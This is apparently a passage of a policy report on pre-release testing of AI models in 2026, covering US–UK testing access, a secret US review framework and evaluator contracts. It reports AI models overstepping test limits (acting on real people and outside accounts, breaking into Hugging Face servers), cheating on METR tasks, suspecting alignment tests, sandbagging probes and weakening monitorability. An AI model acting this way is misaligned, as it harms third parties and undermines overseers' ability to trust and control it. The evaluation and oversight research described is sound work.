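| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Withheld |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Tested in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Reported as withheld, unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Tested before release |

It is also uncertain whether the White House's request caused Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did, and calls the request an order. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. The model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".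 If so, the policy predates September, though perhaps the specific request does not. Most likely, Anthropic knew what the White House wanted and complied, since the export ban in June had given it strong reason to.

### The argument for American review first

The official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave as background the White House's growing concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

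There are good reasons for this request. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers everyone who has not yet fixed them. If the developer is American, the US government will want its own agencies to examine the model first, and the British government would probably want the same if the best models were British. A version without safeguards is more dangerous still, and running it in more places creates more chances for it to leak or get out of control. The request, as Politico reported it, was also for a delay, which is much milder than a ban.

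A recent incident at the British institute gave the argument some support, though the officials quoted in the press did not cite it as their reason. Mythos 5 acted against real people during a British government test, with internet access that the testers had deliberately enabled. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But it describes the incident as one of several across the sector, which is a reason for stricter security at every testing site, not only in London.

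The theft argument has a weakness too. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, the companies are an easier target for foreign spies than the institute is, and keeping a model from an ally for a few weeks does little to prevent theft. The institute also adds little risk if it uses the model through an interface on the developer's servers, although a stolen login could still be dangerous.

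Security was only part of the explanation. The official's first reason was "because they're American companies", which is a claim about who should come first. The British institute also tested Astra, even though OpenAI itself had placed that model in a critical category for cyber capability. US agencies may already have finished testing Astra by then, which would be the order the White House wanted. Otherwise, the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

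Thorough testing takes weeks, so even a short delay can exclude the institute without a formal ban. If a company launches a model a few days after the US review ends, the institute has little or no time to test it before release. The 2024 joint tests suggest a way to avoid this. The two institutes examined the same models over the same period, so neither had to wait for the other, and American agencies could still have received any alarming result at once.

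Excluding the British institute also disadvantages people outside government, because the institute still publishes findings from its pre-release tests, which its US counterpart seems to have stopped doing. If only American agencies see a model before launch, the public may get no independent government account of it.

### The reversal and the tests since

On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Reuters, in its summary for The Straits Times, said American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to Butcher, the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as the two companies named in September.

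For some weeks the only evidence for the reversal was a report in The Telegraph. On December 2 the AI Security Institute published better evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-release testing and includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to November 9, so Anthropic must have given the institute the model within about a month of The Telegraph's report, or even before it. The release date does not show whether US agencies got access first.

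The institute found that in 96% of cases, this version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance not to. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so its good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. The result does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything.

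The report's wider subject is monitorability, the extent to which other systems can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. Developers commonly use one language model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both. In May 2026 the institute predicted that this kind of oversight would erode without effective intervention. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the relevant properties through the institute's pre-release tests from then on and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

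Gaps in access hurt this kind of work more than they hurt a one-off test, because researchers need comparable measurements on successive models to see a trend. If they miss a release, they can partly fill the gap later by testing the public version, but the safeguards around that version may change what they measure. By then, the developer can no longer act on the result before launch.

### What a British law could change

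When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute had no enforceable right to access. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute was continuing to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic. A minister then had to persuade the US government to change its mind, and he succeeded within weeks. That speaks well of British diplomacy and the institute's reputation. But there is no public sign of a written guarantee of access, and the White House could ask for the next release to be withheld from the institute too.

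Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. On October 12, 2026, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that these companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Butcher describes changes to how operators of critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, which would not give the institute any right to conduct tests.

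The AI Security Institute took a gentler line the same day in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said it did not wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers", offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards, and named its American counterpart as a partner. The institute may simply believe in this approach, but one would also expect it from a body that needs the goodwill of the companies it tests, since a developer may be less willing to open its models to a tester that is campaigning to regulate it.

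Parliament could still make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Companies that want British customers, as most do, would then have to allow it. Such a law would have covered Fable 5.1, but it might not have covered Mythos 5.1, the version the institute was missing, because Anthropic was offering that one only to American organizations. A British law also could not overrule an American export ban. A company subject to both would have to keep the model out of Britain, and the institute would then have neither the early version nor the public one.

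## The 2026 US review framework and its trusted partners

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office behind the request about British testers, also has a large part in a wider arrangement for deciding who may use a powerful new model first. President Trump ordered the creation of this arrangement in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. Participation is voluntary, as it is under the US institute's agreements with developers. Besides testing, the arrangement has the government and the developer choose "trusted partners," organizations that may use a model before the general public. The administration has published the order but withheld the framework that implements it and the names of the partners.

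### What the order provides

In Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days for two tasks. They had to consult other officials, including the director of NIST, the US institute's parent agency, but NIST does not lead either task.

The agencies' tasks included developing a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

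The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to select the trusted partners. According to the order, their early access is meant to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure." A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so there is a good case for giving defenders access first.

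In the order, the 30 days run up to the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, keeps this wording and suggests critical infrastructure companies as an example. Press accounts often get the period slightly wrong. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, for example, describes it as the 30 days before release.

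The difference matters because the order envisages a stage between the government's review and the public release, and sets no limit on its length. The public could therefore get a model well over 30 days after the government did. The role of private evaluators such as METR is also unclear. Critics of the framework call the government's 30 days exclusive. The order does not use that word, but an evaluator who tested the model during that time might count as a partner who received it too early.

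Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This restricts only what officials can do under that section. Developers that decline a voluntary review now know how quickly the government can act under separate powers, as it did in June when it restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department imposed those restrictions ten days after Trump signed the order and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the framework.

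### The first trusted partners

The government was approving partners before the framework existed. On June 26, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 for what it called "a small group of trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). There were 20 partners, and Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving customers one at a time. The general release followed on July 9, so the partners had exclusive access for about two weeks.

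Developers had previously drawn up such lists themselves. Anthropic chose who could use its cybersecurity model through a program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. Constantin reported in July that both lists would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and repeated that companies take part voluntarily. The denial does not strictly contradict the reports, since approving a customer is different from approving a release. Under the reported arrangement, an organization seeking early access would have to satisfy both the government and the developer.

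### What is known of the framework

A White House official told reporters on August 3 that the framework had been complete by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through it with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who described these meetings to journalists.

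The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop*, published after the meeting. It reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. The classified benchmark may help clarify them, but it measures only cyber capabilities, so a developer could not use it to determine whether a model that is unusually good at biology is covered.

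*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the exemption leaves the Chinese models that worry Washington most outside the review, though a voluntary American review could hardly have reached them anyway. Some American makers of open models are unhappy with the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

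During the review, Axios reports, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models." Axios does not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes them to be the developer's own staff, which is the more natural reading. If she is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a model it has not released, which earlier proposals for governing AI mostly did not cover. The restriction could also make it harder for other outside testers to get access, because a company that has to keep its own engineers away from a model will probably not give access to an outside academic.

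Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This avoids the uncertainty that came with the US institute's test of an early version of o1, but it leaves the developer less time to act on a finding, probably too little to retrain the model before launch.

Officials from several parts of the administration will conduct the review, so no single office is accountable for it. Many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the framework. Companies that might qualify but were not at the meeting know little about the review, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that they won't volunteer for it as a result.

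### The dispute over secrecy

By August 4 it was clear that the White House would not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework or keep it secret. Asked about this, the White House official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

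On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, and included the National Fair Housing Alliance. They accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but not the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that Congress needs to see these while it writes AI legislation, and that rules known only to the largest companies could favor those companies over smaller and open-source developers.

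Protect Democracy, the nonprofit behind the court complaint, had already tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. The group sent requests to four agencies on August 7 and sued on September 1, when none had produced a record. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms of Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the same executive order created.

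The government replied on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index as follows.

| Withheld material | Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
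|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 1 | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| Messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 28 | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index supports the official's statement that the framework was finished on time, and shows that it is seven pages long. The earliest message about partners is dated the day before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their partner-only releases, so it very likely concerns one of those releases. The latest shows that the government was still clearing partners in September. The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind the framework and Gold Eagle. That draft includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

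Exemption 1 protects information that the government has classified for national security reasons, and the letter warns of "grave damage" from disclosure. For Exemption 3, the government relies on a 2015 law that protects information that companies share about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government says it derived the partners' names from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

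Protect Democracy had anticipated the argument about classification in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the brief it filed with the suit. The brief pointed out that the order classifies only the benchmark, and that officials had described the framework as unclassified and disclosed it to private companies. The group says it wants to know how the government grants or refuses access, so that the public can judge whether favoritism plays a part, and that it does not want the benchmark or the thresholds. It also contrasts the secrecy with the response after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and another outside evaluator had published their own analysis.

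The government has a much stronger case for withholding the partners' names than for withholding the framework. If the names were public, thieves would know where to look for an exceptionally capable hacking model, and a developer can reasonably object to having its customer list published. Neither point justifies withholding the criteria for choosing partners, if the framework contains any. The claim of classification is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless he was speaking loosely or the government classified the text afterward. Officials had also already gone through the framework with several of the companies it would apply to, so it is difficult to present it as an internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and there seems to have been none since.

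### Researchers whose subject is not security

The government has published no way to get early access for a researcher who studies, say, whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Section 3 of the order mentions researchers once, where it allows the agencies to share their assessments of models' cyber capabilities with them "as appropriate." That would give a researcher the results of someone else's security test, without access to the model. The order contains no application procedure for trusted partners. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a researcher who was turned down would have no grounds to challenge the decision under it.

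The stated purpose of partners' access is a further obstacle. "Secure innovation" could cover many things, but cybersecurity is the only field the order names, and the partners whose type is known run or defend critical infrastructure. Some of them may still be interested in testing for bias. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help community banks and rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A bank with such a model could in principle check how the model assesses loan applicants from different ethnic groups. But the public hasn't seen the terms that determine whether the bank may use the model for anything besides defending its computers.

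Outsiders cannot check the government's own tests for such gaps either. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks." The September letter, whose signatories include the National Fair Housing Alliance, asks the White House to publish the framework. If the White House agreed, researchers could at least read the rules, but the letter does not ask for its signatories or anyone else to be allowed to test models.

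Under the order, a developer may still invite a bias researcher to test a model, particularly one that is not covered. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies also signed a White House commitment on September 30 that includes independent audits. An audit could include bias, but a firm hired for the purpose would usually conduct it, and a researcher with her own question would still need the developer's permission. Congress could go further. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among the bills that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

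## Contracts with private evaluators

A few private organizations also test models before release, at the developer's invitation and under contract. OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the contracts its evaluators sign. The terms give OpenAI considerable power over what evaluators publish. Evaluators have still published some unflattering findings, though outsiders would not necessarily know if OpenAI had blocked others.

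### The evaluators and their subjects

METR tests how much a model can do on its own, as it did with Claude Mythos 5. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests whether a model could help with practical work in virology, and Irregular tests its ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI brought in outside evaluators on all these subjects for GPT-5 in 2025. The company names biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as the key areas for independent evaluation, and does not mention bias.

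Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 shows why such evaluators ask for more than a model's answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo tested the model for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Apollo indicated to the model that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and 52% of these samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition.

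METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports on AI models between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve cover American models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR produced each of these in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

Developers sometimes ask outsiders to review their testing methods rather than run tests. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see what a malicious user might achieve the same way. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat this, so METR and other reviewers spent several weeks commenting on the method. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This helps protect unwelcome advice,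 but nothing in the contract excerpts requires OpenAI to do the same for an evaluator's findings.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits. He told Fortune that companies were working out the norms on their own, with "no one forcing them to work with third-party experts" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal ones, to be used "where appropriate."

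### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative," so individual evaluators may have negotiated different terms. The excerpts also seem to come from more than one contract. Most of the text calls the evaluator "Supplier," but the passage that limits confidentiality to two years refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party." An evaluator may therefore have signed the strict terms without the exceptions that soften them.

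An evaluator may use its results for noncommercial research and publication, but must first submit them to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing." OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit OpenAI to those grounds, and the excerpt sets no deadline for an answer. If an evaluator concluded a week before launch that a model could help a novice produce a pathogen, OpenAI could refuse approval or not reply until after the launch, and the evaluator would have to stay silent in the meantime. A review for accuracy could also turn into an argument about the conclusion, since experts can honestly disagree about how much help a model gives.

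**Outputs of unreleased models.** OpenAI's contract treats unreleased models as confidential, along with their outputs and anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. For many findings, this only means waiting for the launch. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots," some of which never reach the public, such as models with reduced safeguards. Results from these models best show what a model can do, but read literally, the clause keeps them confidential indefinitely unless OpenAI agrees to publication. The same would apply if OpenAI cancelled a release because of what an evaluator found.

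The contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator who was refused permission to publish might be unable to say so. Readers who see no report can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing, ran out of time or was not allowed to publish. Secrecy also makes it harder for evaluators to compare offers and negotiate better ones. OpenAI has eased this problem by publishing excerpts from the contract, because information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator is no longer confidential.

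The evaluator also promises to use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. If it found a weakness that probably affected other companies' models, it would need OpenAI's permission to warn those companies.

Under one contract excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. On those terms, information that OpenAI shared about o1 just before its release in December 2024 would become free to publish only around December 2026. A warning published then could help researchers check the company's past claims, but it would come too late to help the model's customers.

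The same excerpt contains a more useful exception for noncommercial research. A researcher may publish results without approval if the results come from the version OpenAI has made available to the public. An evaluator with an unwelcome finding could wait for the launch, repeat the test on the public model, and publish if the result was the same. This would often work for a bias test but not for a test that needed the safeguards off, because the exception expressly excludes results from versions the public never had.

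An evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must first try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts permits an evaluator to report an alarming result to a government institute on its own initiative.

**Payment.** OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or API credits, and promises that payment never depends on the results. The promise appears in the post but not in the contract excerpts. It rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator may still want another contract, which OpenAI has no duty to offer.

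Evaluators differ on whether to take money from the companies whose models they test. METR refuses compensation for its evaluations and accepts only access and free use of the models. It can afford to because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no funding for other engagements. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that evaluators would not depend on money from the company they are testing. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the fund's founding members, so the industry would have a large say in it. The fund also would not guarantee access, because each developer would still decide who could test its models.

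### What evaluators have published

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how OpenAI uses its rights. Before the model's preview in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) stated in its published summary that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary.

METR's summary said that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This was Sol's "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged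 that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that had become public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on anything else. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight," though it supported the arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

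Lucas Sato of METR has described what was cut from a METR report in an earlier review by OpenAI. The cuts included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take his word for this, but the kinds of material he lists are more consistent with a confidentiality review than with an attempt to hide a bad result.

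METR has criticized Anthropic more directly. For a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It disagreed about how well Anthropic's alignment tests could detect misbehavior, partly because the model may have known it was being tested. In May, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

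An evaluator with deep access can therefore publish a finding that the company dislikes. But the May review appeared about three months after the report it criticized, too late to influence Anthropic's earlier decision, though it could still influence later ones. It also questioned an argument, which a company can tolerate more easily than a demand to postpone a launch.

Lack of time is a more common complaint than censorship. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough to find obvious problems. But Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. METR has had more time for work not tied to a launch. One of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with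 a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Developers also influence how evaluators test. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators who measure capabilities to include at least one baseline run through Codex, its own coding agent. This request is technically sound, because a model's score depends partly on its "harness," the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work, and a poor harness can make a capable model look weak. In one UK institute test, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%. But an evaluator that adopts all of a developer's advice may end up repeating the developer's own test, so it matters who has the final say over the method.

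### The AEF-1 standard

Some evaluators have written their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, launched in 2025 with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The launch notice, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI, the research organization RAND, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US institute, also spoke and is listed first among the standard's 26 authors.

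AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated." Charnock and colleagues report that it also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results, and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If ordinary users can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well. What counts as "sufficient" is open to argument, so it matters a great deal what an evaluator does when it gets too little access.

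SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, has adopted it, and has published how it meets the standard. It asks developers for a version of the model close to the one planned for release and another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports disclose which versions it tested, how long it had them, and whether the access was too limited for a proper assessment. This disclosure gives developers a modest incentive to grant fuller access.

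To stay independent, SecureBio refuses funding that depends on results, discloses the funding it accepts, and keeps control of its methods and analysis. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings." SecureBio also withholds biological information that could be dangerous, and says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

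These principles conflict on paper with the terms OpenAI has published. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and under those terms OpenAI could withhold approval from a whole report, including the note about redactions. An evaluator's own standard cannot override a contract it has signed, so either SecureBio has negotiated better terms or it can keep its promise only if OpenAI chooses not to withhold approval. SecureBio has still published its own reports on pre-release tests, including one on GPT-5.5. AEF-1 would offer firmer protection if developers wrote its conditions into their contracts.

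SecureBio is the clearest adopter of the standard. People from METR and AVERI helped write it, which suggests support but doesn't commit either organization to following it. The organizations that sent speakers to the launch are not mainly known for work on bias or other social harms, but the standard's authors have some expertise in that area. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, and Divya Siddharth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on giving the public a say in how AI develops. The conditions on access, funding and redaction would suit a bias test as well as a biosecurity test, but a bias researcher would still need an invitation to use them.

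### How much access would be enough

AEF-1 does not specify what access each kind of test needs. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap in a January 2026 paper. One of them, Aidan Homewood, also co-wrote AEF-1. They define three access levels based on the evaluator's access to the model, the information the developer shares, and the time available. The table gives the main elements of each level, which also includes everything in the level above it in the table.

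| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompt checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the reasoning, switch filters on and off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model, see the probabilities of possible next words, see filter responses | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
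| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal activity | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the evaluation |

The paper's main argument for deeper access is that it reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Evaluators can find dangers that shallower tests miss, and they can have the time and information to discover that an alarming result came from a faulty test. The paper reported no known case of outside evaluators having tried AL3's white-box methods on a closed model.

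More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer repeated runs to get a reliable score, which helps when time is short. But some hidden behaviors are very hard to find from outside, however much the evaluator knows about the training data, and an evaluator with only four days can make little use of a large set of internal reports.

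Developers who give evaluators deeper access have to assign staff to it and risk leaks. Attackers have targeted at least one evaluator, METR, which disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage such risks with tools other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator does, and supervised rooms for reading documents. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach."

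Many evaluations give outsiders too little time to meet even AL1, and the paper identifies no company that appears to have given them more than 20 business days. METR's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol came much closer to AL1 in the access it gave to the model. The paper relies on public documents, so some evaluators may have had better terms than it shows. Its levels are also its own interpretation of the European code's requirement for "appropriate" access, and a regulator could read that requirement differently.

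### Privacy for the evaluator

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators, like developers, need to keep some information private, and that current arrangements mostly neglect the evaluators' need. They describe the problem using sets, where P is the information a party wants to keep private, R is the information it needs from the other party, and the subscripts M and E stand for the model's owner and the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private, so that P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> is not empty. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to keep private, so that P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> is not empty either.

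The evaluator's most important secret is usually its test questions. Most evaluators reach a model through the developer's API, so the developer could in principle record every question. If the questions later ended up in training data, the next model might score well from memory. Because of this risk, the organizers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld another set. Tests in sensitive fields may also contain dangerous information.

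A developer that knows the method in detail could also tune a model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which programmed cars to recognize an official emissions test and change their behavior during it. An AI developer would not need its model to recognize the test, because the developer usually knows when an evaluation is happening and controls the system throughout.

Evaluators can ask for "zero data retention," a promise that the developer will not store their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues did not know whether outside evaluators were getting this. OpenAI has since said it provided zero data retention for GPT-5 evaluations "where needed," but evaluators have no obvious way to check that a developer keeps the promise. As its own precaution, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, compares models' scores on those with their scores on other tasks, and gives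 developers only summary figures.

There are reasonable arguments against keeping tests too secret. After METR, then called ARC Evals, tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behavior if they had known more about its approach. Outsiders also need to know something about a test to judge its quality. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could help without seeing the tests, by giving evaluators more access and information. They accept that evaluators would then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, which is a drawback when they have only a week.

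The paper suggests protecting both sides with a neutral intermediary, cryptography, or secure hardware. Evaluators have little power to insist on any of these, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse the contract.

A recent pilot tried the hardware approach, using a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer designed to hide data even from the machine's operator. MINT's research newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI worked with OpenMined, which develops privacy software, on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The design let an evaluator approve code it could not read, because the software would restrict the hidden parts to operations that could not send the evaluator's prompts elsewhere. Fully rebuilding the model's code for this proved too large a task. Nobody could check some of the proprietary code this way, so the pilot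 did not provide the full guarantee. Flash-Lite is also a small model, and protecting a test of a much larger one would probably be harder.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models acted on outside systems during hacking tests at both the UK institute and Irregular, which gave developers a strong reason to watch evaluators more closely. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incidents on August 4.

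Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during the British test. The institute had told the models which systems they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without authorization, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute detected the activity on July 28, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on August 3.

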